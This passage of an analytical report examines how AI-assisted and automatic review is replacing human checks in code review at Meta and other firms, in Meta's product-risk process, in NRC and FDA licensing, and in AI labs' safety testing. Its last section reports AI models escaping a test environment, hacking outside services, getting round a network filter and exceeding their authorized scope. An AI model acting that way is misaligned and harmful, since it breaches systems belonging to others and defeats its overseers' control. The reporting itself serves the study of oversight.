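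These measures could easily miss slower or rarer kinds of harm. Suppose 2% of pull requests are reversals, and one change in 1,000 has a serious flaw that a careful reader would catch half the time. If people stop reading the changes, twice as many serious flaws get through. If engineers eventually reverse all of them, the share of reversals rises from 2% to 2.05%. In a month with 15,000 pull requests, the number of reversals would rise from 300 to about 307 or 308, while chance alone moves the monthly number by about 17.

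Developers also can't reverse a flawed change until someone notices the flaw, and fewer people were now reading the code. The check on repairs looked only at fixes by the original author, so it missed bugs that a colleague fixed. The researchers had no data on incidents, and they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. Without the company's list of reported bugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones.

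Review has also thinned outside this company. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted human review comments in leading open-source AI projects. For changes not attributed to AI, reviewers wrote 4.13 comments per thousand lines in January 2024 and 1.96 in March 2026. The rate would also fall if changes grew longer while reviewers stayed just as careful, so it is weaker evidence than the company's silent approvals. But it suggests that organizations can't assume their reviewers still check human-written code as carefully as they used to.

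### Meta's automatic approvals

Meta made the decision to do without human reviewers explicitly. Over a year, the average change that a person submitted there doubled in length, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, attribute more than 80% of that 51% to AI agents. Human reviewers were falling behind, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta's answer was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves some changes itself and sends the rest to people. A change has to pass every stage that applies to it:

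1. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible, and the rules depend on who or what wrote it. Human authors need a suitable role and must belong to a team that is on call for its own software. Many automated changes come from RACER, an AI tool that follows stored instructions for jobs such as deleting unused code. Each set of instructions needs a clean record over 60 days, including no production incidents, and has a daily limit on how many changes it can land. RADAR never approves changes to code that falls under American financial reporting law.
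2. A machine-learning model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other changes. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5%. For automated changes, the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a good record.
3. A language model reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as new tests or tidier formatting, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and a single sign of risk sends the change to a human.
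4. The results of Meta's automatic tests must be acceptable. For human-written changes, RADAR checks this at the start.
5. An automated change then lands after a delay in which a person can still reject it. The author of a human-written change can land it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter test, nobody has to review it at all.

When a program makes the same mechanical edit in thousands of places without using a language model, the edits skip most of these checks. Engineers approve the program once, and RADAR doesn't examine each edit. Organizations within Meta can also adjust the limits, so the layers are not equally strong everywhere. One has loosened the risk-score limit for automated changes so far that it relies on the language model's review instead.

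Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720, with a peak of more than 25,000 reviews a day. The median time its changes spent waiting for review or under review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. They also say that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took over 330% longer, which would make RADAR's median about 77% shorter. A 35% shorter review time could explain only a small part of that difference, so RADAR may receive changes that are quicker to finish anyway.

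### Safe changes or a safe check

Engineers reversed the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR reviews only changes that a model has already judged unlikely to cause trouble, so its incident rate should be lower even if its review adds nothing. Adams and colleagues give an example of the risk score's performance in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes could catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest.

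The ratio of one-fiftieth is little evidence of how well software reviews changes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that when people review all changes, risky ones cause 50 incidents per 100,000 and safe ones cause 1. If software then reviews the safe changes as well as people did, the ratio is one to 50. If it reviews them badly and their incidents double, the ratio is one to 25, which would still look very good even though safe changes would be causing twice as many incidents as before.

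Adams and colleagues don't adjust for this difference in risk, though they acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that unmeasured differences could influence the results. The closest they come is a footnote reporting that experts examined every incident and judged none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". They seem to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, that is useful evidence, but it depends on the hindsight of unnamed experts, and they don't report how many incidents there were. They also calculate the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, of which it landed only 62%.

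Meta raised RADAR's limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, which doubled the pool of eligible changes by adding riskier ones. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not get worse. However, they don't give the approval rate before the move, and their reversal and incident figures cover the whole period, so the average could hide a rise after the move. They also mention that other rules may have changed at the same time. The published figures therefore can't show whether Meta was right to loosen the limit, though it may well have been.

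People did make a difference to some of the changes that RADAR now handles. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of them landed without human revisions. People revised the other 41% first. Many of those revisions may have been matters of taste, and the 41% probably includes changes too risky for RADAR, but reviewers were still doing more than approving changes.

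A randomized trial would settle much of this. Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare them with the rest. Detecting a rise in reversals from 1% to 1.2% would take about 43,000 changes in each group, or less than a week's work at RADAR's peak rate. Incidents are much rarer, so detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000, using the invented rates above, would take about 2.4 million changes in each group. No company would send that many easy changes back to overworked engineers. Meta could get evidence more easily from the human-written changes that land first and get their human review later. The share of those reviews that find a real problem would show fairly directly what RADAR misses, but Adams and colleagues don't report it.

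### Auto-approval elsewhere

Some other companies have published results from similar systems. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe one at Vercel, a website-hosting company, in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The codebase it covers includes Vercel's marketing site, sign-up process and internal tools, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Until recently, a human had to approve each one. Now an AI agent reviews and merges 58% of them on its own, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

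If the agent's merges took no time, the other 42% must have averaged 26 hours to bring the overall average to 10.9. If those changes used to take about 29 hours like the rest, human review became only about 10% faster. They were probably slower to begin with, so the true improvement may be larger. Even so, Vercel seems to have gained most of its speed by letting more than half of its changes merge without waiting for a person.

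Customer.io, which sells marketing software, reports an even sharper fall, from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, the company's Joey Bates says that 500 AI-approved changes caused no production incidents. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if one change in 1,000 normally causes an incident, there is a 61% chance that 500 changes would cause none. The record rules out only a rate above roughly one in 170, which a company would notice without keeping statistics.

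PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, is more cautious. In May, PyTorch (2026) published a playbook for AI coding that one of its developers compiled from team discussions. The team plans to build an open-source version of RADAR that would replace a colleague's approval only when the author is a maintainer who can already approve changes to the same files. The stated aim is to speed up changes that are easy to review without lowering the standard. PyTorch doesn't accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main codebase. It also plans an AI checker that would work alongside human reviewers and look for things they forget when tired.

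The playbook also proposes a softer veto. The person who knows a part of the code best would get a fixed period in which nobody can merge a change to it without her endorsement. After that, an ordinary review would be enough. This limits how long an absent expert can delay a change, but like other approvals by default, it would let changes through without the expert reading them when she is busy.

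Tool vendors are making auto-approval available to companies that could not build it themselves. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, administrators can let GitHub's AI reviewer give approvals that count towards the number a change needs. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and an approval lapses if the author changes the code afterwards. A few days earlier, GitHub had extended its AI reviewer to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. A company could therefore end up with one vendor's AI both writing and reviewing its changes, which makes shared mistakes likely.

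Another vendor, Greptile, automatically approves only changes that get a perfect score from its AI reviewer. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* recommends auto-approval for low-risk changes and advises against using it for everything. This warning deserves some weight because Greptile would gain from wider use.

Others treat more auto-approval as a goal. VirtusLab, a software consultancy, publishes a scale for rating how well companies handle AI-written code. According to its *Policy-based auto-approval*, a company must track a target of 60% or more of changes approved automatically to reach one of the higher levels. The company is expected, but not required, to compare the software's risk ratings with human reviewers' findings every month, so it could meet the standard without finding out whether the software is right. The easiest way to reach 60% is to loosen the definition of low risk, and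 a manager under pressure to hit the target would have reason to do so.

### Attention moved, or a check lost

On an optimistic reading, companies have stopped wasting their reviewers' time. People can read only so many changes carefully. A typo in a help page doesn't need an experienced engineer, and waiting for one may do more harm than the typo. Meta uses risk ratings at both ends of the scale, as it also ran the randomized trial that gave the riskiest 5% of changes an extra reviewer. The older evidence on approval boards suggests that sending every change through the same heavy check slowed companies down for no visible benefit. On this view, we should expect the share of changes that people review to fall at a company that uses its reviewers well.

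The pessimistic reading is that the check disappeared without anyone deciding to remove it. The company with the mandate set a target for merged pull requests but none for review. Each reviewer had twice as many changes to review and approved more of them without comment, which was a reasonable response to her workload. The merge count measured the gain in speed but not the loss of scrutiny. Someone did decide to introduce AI review and auto-approval, but nobody decided that overloaded engineers should approve changes without comment.

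Which reading is right depends on which changes still get a careful human review. At that company, reviewers commented on 21% of changes by April 2026, down from 39%. If they chose changes without regard to risk, they commented on about 21% of the dangerous ones. If they had instead used the same number of reviews on the riskiest fifth, and a risk score worked as well there as in Meta's example, they would have covered more than 60% of the dangerous changes, compared with about 39% under unselective review before the mandate. The study doesn't break reviews down by risk, so either case is possible, but a company with a risk score could check its own logs in an afternoon.

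Silent approvals make the author wait for a person but leave no evidence that the person found anything to think about. If each of the 146 silent approvals in the earlier table takes a reviewer five minutes, together they take about twelve hours, enough to spend eleven more minutes on each of the 65 changes that got a comment. If reviewers barely read the changes they approve silently, letting software openly approve the safest of them would make the company faster and its remaining reviews better. But if reviewers read a good share of them carefully, the company would lose real scrutiny. The company could find out by planting errors in such changes and checking whether reviewers catch them.

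The same problem remains when the author hasn't read the code. Under PyTorch's playbook, the person who runs an AI agent is accountable for what it writes, but that accountability means little if she can't explain the change. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Because auditors would look only at a sample, Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits to take only a modest amount of time, though nobody has measured this yet.

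An audit of this kind tests whether people understand the code, not whether they would catch a flaw in it. It would at least identify teams in which nobody knows enough to refuse a change for a good reason. Code review also teaches engineers about each other's work. In Meta's paper, Adams and colleagues think that RADAR currently gives up little of this learning because it handles unusually simple changes, but they expect that this may change as it takes on more.

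## Product-risk review at Meta and licensing by US regulators

An engineer can often reverse a bad code change within hours, but a badly designed product feature may hurt people for years before anyone at the company finds out. Meta has nevertheless automated much of the review that looks for such harms, as well as part of its code review. Two US regulators have also given their staff AI tools. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides, among many other things, which new tobacco products may be sold. Regulators' reviews are external checks, but they take time for the same reasons as internal ones, including incomplete files, queues, disagreement and rework.

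### Meta's questionnaire

For years, teams of people at Meta reviewed new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before launch. They checked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. An update could not go out to billions of users without their approval.

At the end of May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself confirms before launch that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and a team can ask for a human opinion.

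Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. In an interview reported by IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said that NPR had mischaracterized the plans and that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said that people write rules in advance for questions that need no nuanced discussion, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything that the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person.

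Sherman and NPR disagree less than it seems. People still decide the rules, but a reviewer no longer looks at each product. For most products, only the team that built the product looks at it.

NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Sherman confirmed that the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Meta could still automate only low-risk decisions in these areas. For example, a new font in a teenager's settings menu affects young people but carries very little risk. The important thing is who decides that a project is low-risk.

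### Who can stop a launch now

A human reviewer can now stop a launch only if the product team asks for a review or the software flags the project, and the software relies at least partly on the team's questionnaire answers. Reviewers have kept their formal authority over the projects they see, but real authority over the rest has moved to the people who write the rules and the teams that answer the questionnaire.

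Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that this worried him because most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. This can happen even when teams answer honestly. A form can ask whether a feature makes users' messages public, but an engineer who knows exactly how the feature works may not be the best judge of whether users will realise their messages are public.

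Written rules also have advantages. Software applies them the same way every time and doesn't leave out any of several hundred privacy laws. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. She also said the systems need human checks.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), by Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, is the company's fullest public account of its risk review. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and experts often used to spend hours collecting information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Protti writes that AI now fills in much of the paperwork, lists the requirements early, and scans proposals and code for problems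 while engineers are still writing. He wants manual work to be the fallback. In most cases, he writes, AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy.

That sounds like more human involvement than the 2025 slide described, but Protti doesn't say whether the experts check every verdict or a sample. He claims that reviews have become faster and outcomes much better but gives no figures for either.

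Suppose Meta does 30,000 reviews a year and software settles 90% of them. If Meta kept the same reviewers, they could spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 3,000, which would improve scrutiny if the software picked the right 3,000. Catching mistakes in the other 27,000 would depend on the audits. If one in 500 of those decisions had a serious problem, there would be 54 such problems a year, and an auditor who rechecked 500 decisions at random would have a 37% chance of finding none. Meta has not said in either account how many decisions it audits or what the audits found.

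### What the old review let through

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, criticized the change in September 2025. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that a risk assessment has to consider who will use a product, in what setting and for what unintended purposes. They say AI can only repeat patterns from its training, so it can't identify new risks. And if Meta trained a model on its own past approvals, the model would learn Meta's past standards.

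A model trained on accounts of hundreds of product scandals can suggest ways a new feature might go wrong, and a rushed reviewer may do no better, so the claim that AI can't identify new risks is too strong. The argument about past approvals is more convincing, but it applies more to a system that learns from old decisions than to one that applies written rules, which is how Sherman describes Meta's. A rule-based system can instead miss a problem because nobody thought to write a rule for it.

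The article's own examples also count against the human review that Meta is giving up. In the worst one, legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist approved an internal policy document that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also cite reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, largely ignored staff who objected to letting minors use chatbots capable of romantic role-play. If the old review was partly a formality, Meta loses less by automating it than its critics suppose, though that doesn't show that the software works as a check.

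As the article points out, automation removes people who might refuse or go to the press. It may also save less time than it appears to. A former employee told NPR that faster assessments seemed almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of each new product regularly finds issues that Meta should have taken more seriously. Errors missed in review would then require rework, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, and users would bear much of the harm in the meantime. A team that measured only its time to launch would see an improvement because it would not count the rework or the harm.

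Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them, so that independent experts can examine them. Outsiders could then compare what Meta expected with what happened. Publication might also make reviewers more careful about what they write down, which would make reviews less useful if their value depends on candid objections.

### The duties behind Meta's review

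Meta can't abolish its privacy review the way a software firm can abolish an approval board. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has supervised Meta since a 2012 agreement between them on how the company handles personal information. Current and former employees told NPR that Meta has to review the privacy of its products as a result. This duty protects the existence of a check much better than its quality, because a company can review every product and still have nobody who would reject one.

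In Europe, the Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to police their services more strictly and protect users from harmful content. According to an internal announcement that NPR obtained, Meta's headquarters in Ireland will keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union. If people there still review features that software clears elsewhere, Meta could compare the two processes by counting the problems the Irish reviewers find in features the software has already cleared.

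### AI in nuclear licensing

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States needs a licence from the NRC, and no chief executive can waive it. In June 2026, Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, made the most direct claim from any regulator that AI has cut the time a check takes, as Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

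The agency's slides on AI list the stages of reviewing a request to run an existing reactor at higher power. NRC staff meet the applicant before it applies, then check whether the application is complete enough to accept. They examine it in detail, draft a safety evaluation with gaps where they lack information, and send the applicant formal questions. The applicant sends supplements, and the staff finish the evaluation.

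The NRC's main AI tool is SimplifAI, which it launched in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes it as an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web. Versions for project managers and technical reviewers come with selected documents and ready-made prompts. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, last updated in December 2025, lists two uses of AI in licensing. Staff were testing the agency's generative AI tool on an application for a new enrichment facility and using Microsoft's Copilot to look for precedents and compare documents. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) describes plans to extend AI in 2026 to acceptance reviews, licensing and inspections.

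So AI mainly helps staff find and compare documents, which is part of the examination. None of these pages gives the time any stage took before and after AI was introduced. NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, an inventory from January 2026, has four entries. The agency had deployed two of them, SimplifAI and Microsoft's assistants. It expects SimplifAI to make decisions more timely but doesn't report that this has happened.

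The agency's other public statements are also more cautious than the June 2026 claim. In March, Sall said most of its uses of AI were still pilots. In September, three months after the claim, FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* quoted the chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, on what she hoped to hear a year later, including that a technical reviewer had found relevant information faster. She said the agency was "exploring" AI in licensing. A pilot could still have taken months off a particular review, and the NRC could settle this by naming the reviews and stages involved.

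The NRC has formally left decisions with its staff. The inventory rules out using AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect, said at a symposium in March that subject experts validate the output throughout. These are statements of policy, and the earlier evidence on reviewers using AI gives some reason to test whether practice matches them when staff are busy. Since an executive order of September 2026, the agency has been replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" on its pages. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the new term refers to the same technologies, so the change is not evidence that they have become more capable reviewers.

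### What else sped up the reviews

The NRC had been finishing reviews early before most of this began. *Licensing Efficiencies* compares planned and actual times for six of them:

| Review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Work below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 construction permit | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 construction permit | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% |
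| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale small reactor design | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 construction permit | 27 | 18 | 11% |

Together the reviews took 99 months, 19% less than the 122 the NRC had planned. Part of the gap may exist only because the plans allowed more time than needed. AI can't explain much of it. The NRC approved the NuScale design in May 2025, three months before it launched SimplifAI. It attributes the faster Hermes 2 review to the reuse of environmental information from Hermes 1. TerraPower's review finished furthest ahead of plan, by nine months, but SimplifAI existed for at most the last four and a half months of that review.

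Much of the acceleration comes from changes in procedure and management rather than AI. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews and changes in management with shortening permit schedules by up to eight months, and mentions AI only as a further opportunity. NRC staff also tried matching the scope of a review to the risk involved, which cut the estimated work on two applications by 320 and 180 hours. A general environmental statement for new reactors, if the agency adopts it, would save roughly 6,000 staff hours per application.

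Some of the changes affect how thoroughly the agency reviews applications. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, now concentrates on novel and noteworthy issues. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. It also requires fixed deadlines, and the agency has adopted 18 months for new reactors and 12 for licence renewals. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the order also requires caps on the hourly fees that applicants pay, set to enforce the deadlines. The NRC has to recover most of its budget from fees. Once a review reached its cap, further questions would bring in no money, so a reviewer with doubts would face pressure from the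 budget as well as the deadline.

One of two October 2026 rules that continue the trend lets reactor license applicants reuse test data and analysis from the energy and defence departments' reactor projects. Some opponents told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that this could weaken independent oversight, and senators had already asked in May about "skipped steps" under the push for efficiency. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the agency's answer that the rule does not allow it to forgo an independent review.

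The other rule concerns hearings where members of the public contest a licence. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports limits of 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity. A hearing will now start soon after the agency admits an objection, instead of waiting for staff to finish their technical review. Overlapping the hearing and the review may save more time than a chatbot would, since hearings often used to take years. But objectors will sometimes have to argue their case before seeing the staff's findings.

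### Fewer reviewers and more applications

The NRC is speeding up licensing while it loses staff. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors. Congress gave it new hiring and pay powers in 2024, but by July 2026 it had used them only to award $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Its workforce planning tool is also late.

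Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He was most worried about losing senior experts, whom he expected interns and fellows to replace.

Naito's inequality shows how much these losses could matter. If applications rise by 30% and review hours fall by 15%, each application gets 35% fewer hours. AI and the other reforms would then have to save about a third of the work on each application to keep the examination as thorough as before. If they saved only 20%, the agency could still meet its deadlines, but reviewers would read each application less thoroughly.

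The NRC's inventory describes SimplifAI partly as a way to keep institutional knowledge when staff leave. This is sensible, since a new reviewer could use it to find in minutes a precedent that her predecessor remembered. But the tool will tend to be weakest where the documents lack the relevant information and an experienced reviewer would have known what to ask. Junior reviewers may also be more likely to accept its errors, since the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier followed wrong advice far more often than the most experienced. An agency that replaces senior reviewers with junior ones and a chatbot therefore has more reason than most to test how the junior reviewers handle wrong answers. The inspector general lists planning for AI and assessing its impact among the agency's most serious challenges, though this doesn't necessarily mean that anything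 has gone wrong.

### Faster applicants

Applicants are getting AI tools too. In March 2026, the Department of Energy announced a test with national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar, in which AI converted a safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team of people would take four to six weeks. The time saved is small compared with an 18-month review, and it comes before the review starts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, an expert likened the result to a first draft. The tool found missing and inconsistent information in the source documents, but it needed work on distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges, and reviewers have to catch that kind of error.

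Easier drafting is less likely to flood the NRC with submissions than it is to flood a software company, because applying to build a reactor is a major commitment. It may make applications longer, but if better drafts reduce the rounds of questions, both applicants and the NRC benefit. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) describes those questions and answers as the dominant part of the interaction between them. His proposed system, developed at Argonne National Laboratory, would add a lightweight exchange alongside the formal requests for information. He claims it would cut labour by up to 77% and review time by 65%, which would shorten an 18-month review to about six months. These are the developers' own estimates for a proposal, and they depend on industry and government agreeing to use the system.

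### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA's tobacco centre is slower than the NRC. It took nearly five years to decide on ZYN nicotine pouches and nearly four to authorize the Vuse Alto e-cigarette, according to *From Queue to Quality*, a September 2026 proposal from the R Street Institute. The institute is an advocacy group that wants faster decisions on products less harmful than cigarettes. A manufacturer may not legally sell a new tobacco product until the FDA finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which requires weighing its effect on the whole population, including smokers who might switch and people who have never smoked.

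According to the institute, the FDA completed a pilot of AI-assisted scientific review in 2025 and introduced Elsa, an internal assistant that summarises documents, compares labels and analyses reports of possible health problems. It later extended AI to premarket reviews, inspections and other work. The institute wants the tobacco centre to use AI for repetitive tasks, such as checking that a file is complete, searching thousands of pages for evidence, comparing tables and spotting contradictions. People would still judge whether a study is trustworthy and whether a product would help or harm public health. This division resembles the one You and colleagues propose for scientific journals.

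The institute's strongest point is that delay can lead to deaths. Smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year, and some smokers might switch if safer products were available sooner. The institute concedes that nobody can calculate the harm from delay precisely. A wrong approval could also lead to deaths, for example if a product attracts teenagers who would never have smoked, and a reviewer who reads the file too quickly might miss evidence of that risk.

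AI's effect so far is harder to establish. The tobacco centre reported that it cut its backlog by about 70% during 2025 and cleared the queue for the initial administrative check. In a pilot, it also reviewed six nicotine pouches in three months. The institute cites both as proof that faster review is possible but doesn't attribute either to AI. Refusing applications quickly shrinks a backlog as much as approving them does. The FDA has not released details of the pouch pilot, so it may just have reviewed those products ahead of others.

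Suppose, as an invented example, that an application waits five years for a decision and staff work on it for six months of that time, spending three of those months on repetitive tasks. If AI did those tasks ten times as fast, it would directly save 2.7 months out of 60. But staff would now need 3.3 months for each application instead of six, so they could decide 1.8 times as many and the queue would shrink. Nearly all the benefit to a manufacturer would come from the shorter wait, and that benefit would disappear if the FDA cut its staff in proportion.

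### Three cases compared

| | Meta | NRC | FDA tobacco review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI does | Forms, most first decisions | Searching and comparing documents | Summaries and comparisons across the FDA; its use on tobacco is unclear |
| Who controls the tool | The company under review | The regulator | The regulator |
| Time saved by AI | No figure published | "Months", according to an official | No figure known |
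| Outside count of missed harms | None known | None known | None known |

Most of the figures in these cases come from the organizations themselves. The 90% figure that made Meta's programme famous came from its own planning documents and is a share of assessments, not of risk or time. The main independent figure is GAO's count of departing NRC staff, which concerns review capacity, not what reviewers catch.

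Meta probably removed the most delay, because an instant decision eliminates waiting as well as reading. The regulators seem to use AI to help people read, so people still make the decisions, but this saves time only where reading was the bottleneck. The NRC also changed deadlines, overlapped stages and narrowed scope during the same period, so nobody outside the agency can separate the effects of those changes from those of AI.

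The regulators' arrangement is better for control, because the NRC chooses the documents and prompts for its own reviewers and applicants can't adjust them. Meta profits from its launches and also owns the tool, writes the rules and audits the results. But a regulator may still have to meet a deadline it did not choose, as the NRC does.

Missed harms are hard to count in all three cases. Reactor accidents are so rare that a weaker review could go unnoticed for decades, and the health effects of a nicotine product may take as long to appear. An outside body such as GAO or the inspector general could find out sooner whether reactor reviews had weakened by testing AI-assisted staff on a dozen old applications from the NRC's archives. It would choose applications that the staff had never seen and whose designs were changed because of the original reviewers' questions, then count how many of those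 problems the staff found. The test would still miss any problem that the original reviewers had overlooked.

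## Safety checks at AI companies in competition

No American regulator has to approve a new AI model before its developer trains or releases it, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve a new reactor before it is built. The checks on the most capable models are mostly the developers' own, so managers can loosen them when a rival gets close. These companies also have better AI tools than almost anyone. If AI can make internal checks fast enough for companies to keep them under competition, it should happen early at these companies.

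### Checks that gave way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the training of more capable models to specific safeguards. PC Gamer quotes a passage that required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its safeguards couldn't keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The July version of the policy still has an appendix on competitors.

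Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. That is a serious argument, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But the exception applies when the temptation to skip safeguards is strongest. By the Epoch figures given earlier, a leading model typically stays in first place for about seven weeks, so a promise that binds only companies with a significant lead will seldom apply.

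OpenAI's testing got shorter without any change of policy. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine its newest models, down from months for earlier models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

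Automated tests run all night and may find in a week the problems that people used to find in two months, or they may never find them. The shorter timetable alone doesn't show which is true. OpenAI could have found out by running its one-week tests on the original GPT-4 and counting how many of the problems found in the six-month review they caught.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies kept to other checks, though most took effect only after accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a restricted way to run code,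 then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for succeeding, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it collected evidence from smaller ones. It also had early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed one of its models for that reason before.

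On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI gave no end date. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

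On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases, after internet access had mistakenly been left open in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks.

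In the longest delay, which no incident prompted, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour, and will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January.

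The table lists these delays with two from earlier in the year and my estimate of the cause of each.

| Delay | Length | Main cause | Could faster coordination have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of a training run (February) | 3 days | Rework after a check caught bad behaviour | No |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks (April) | About a month | Review queue, then rebuilding | Partly |
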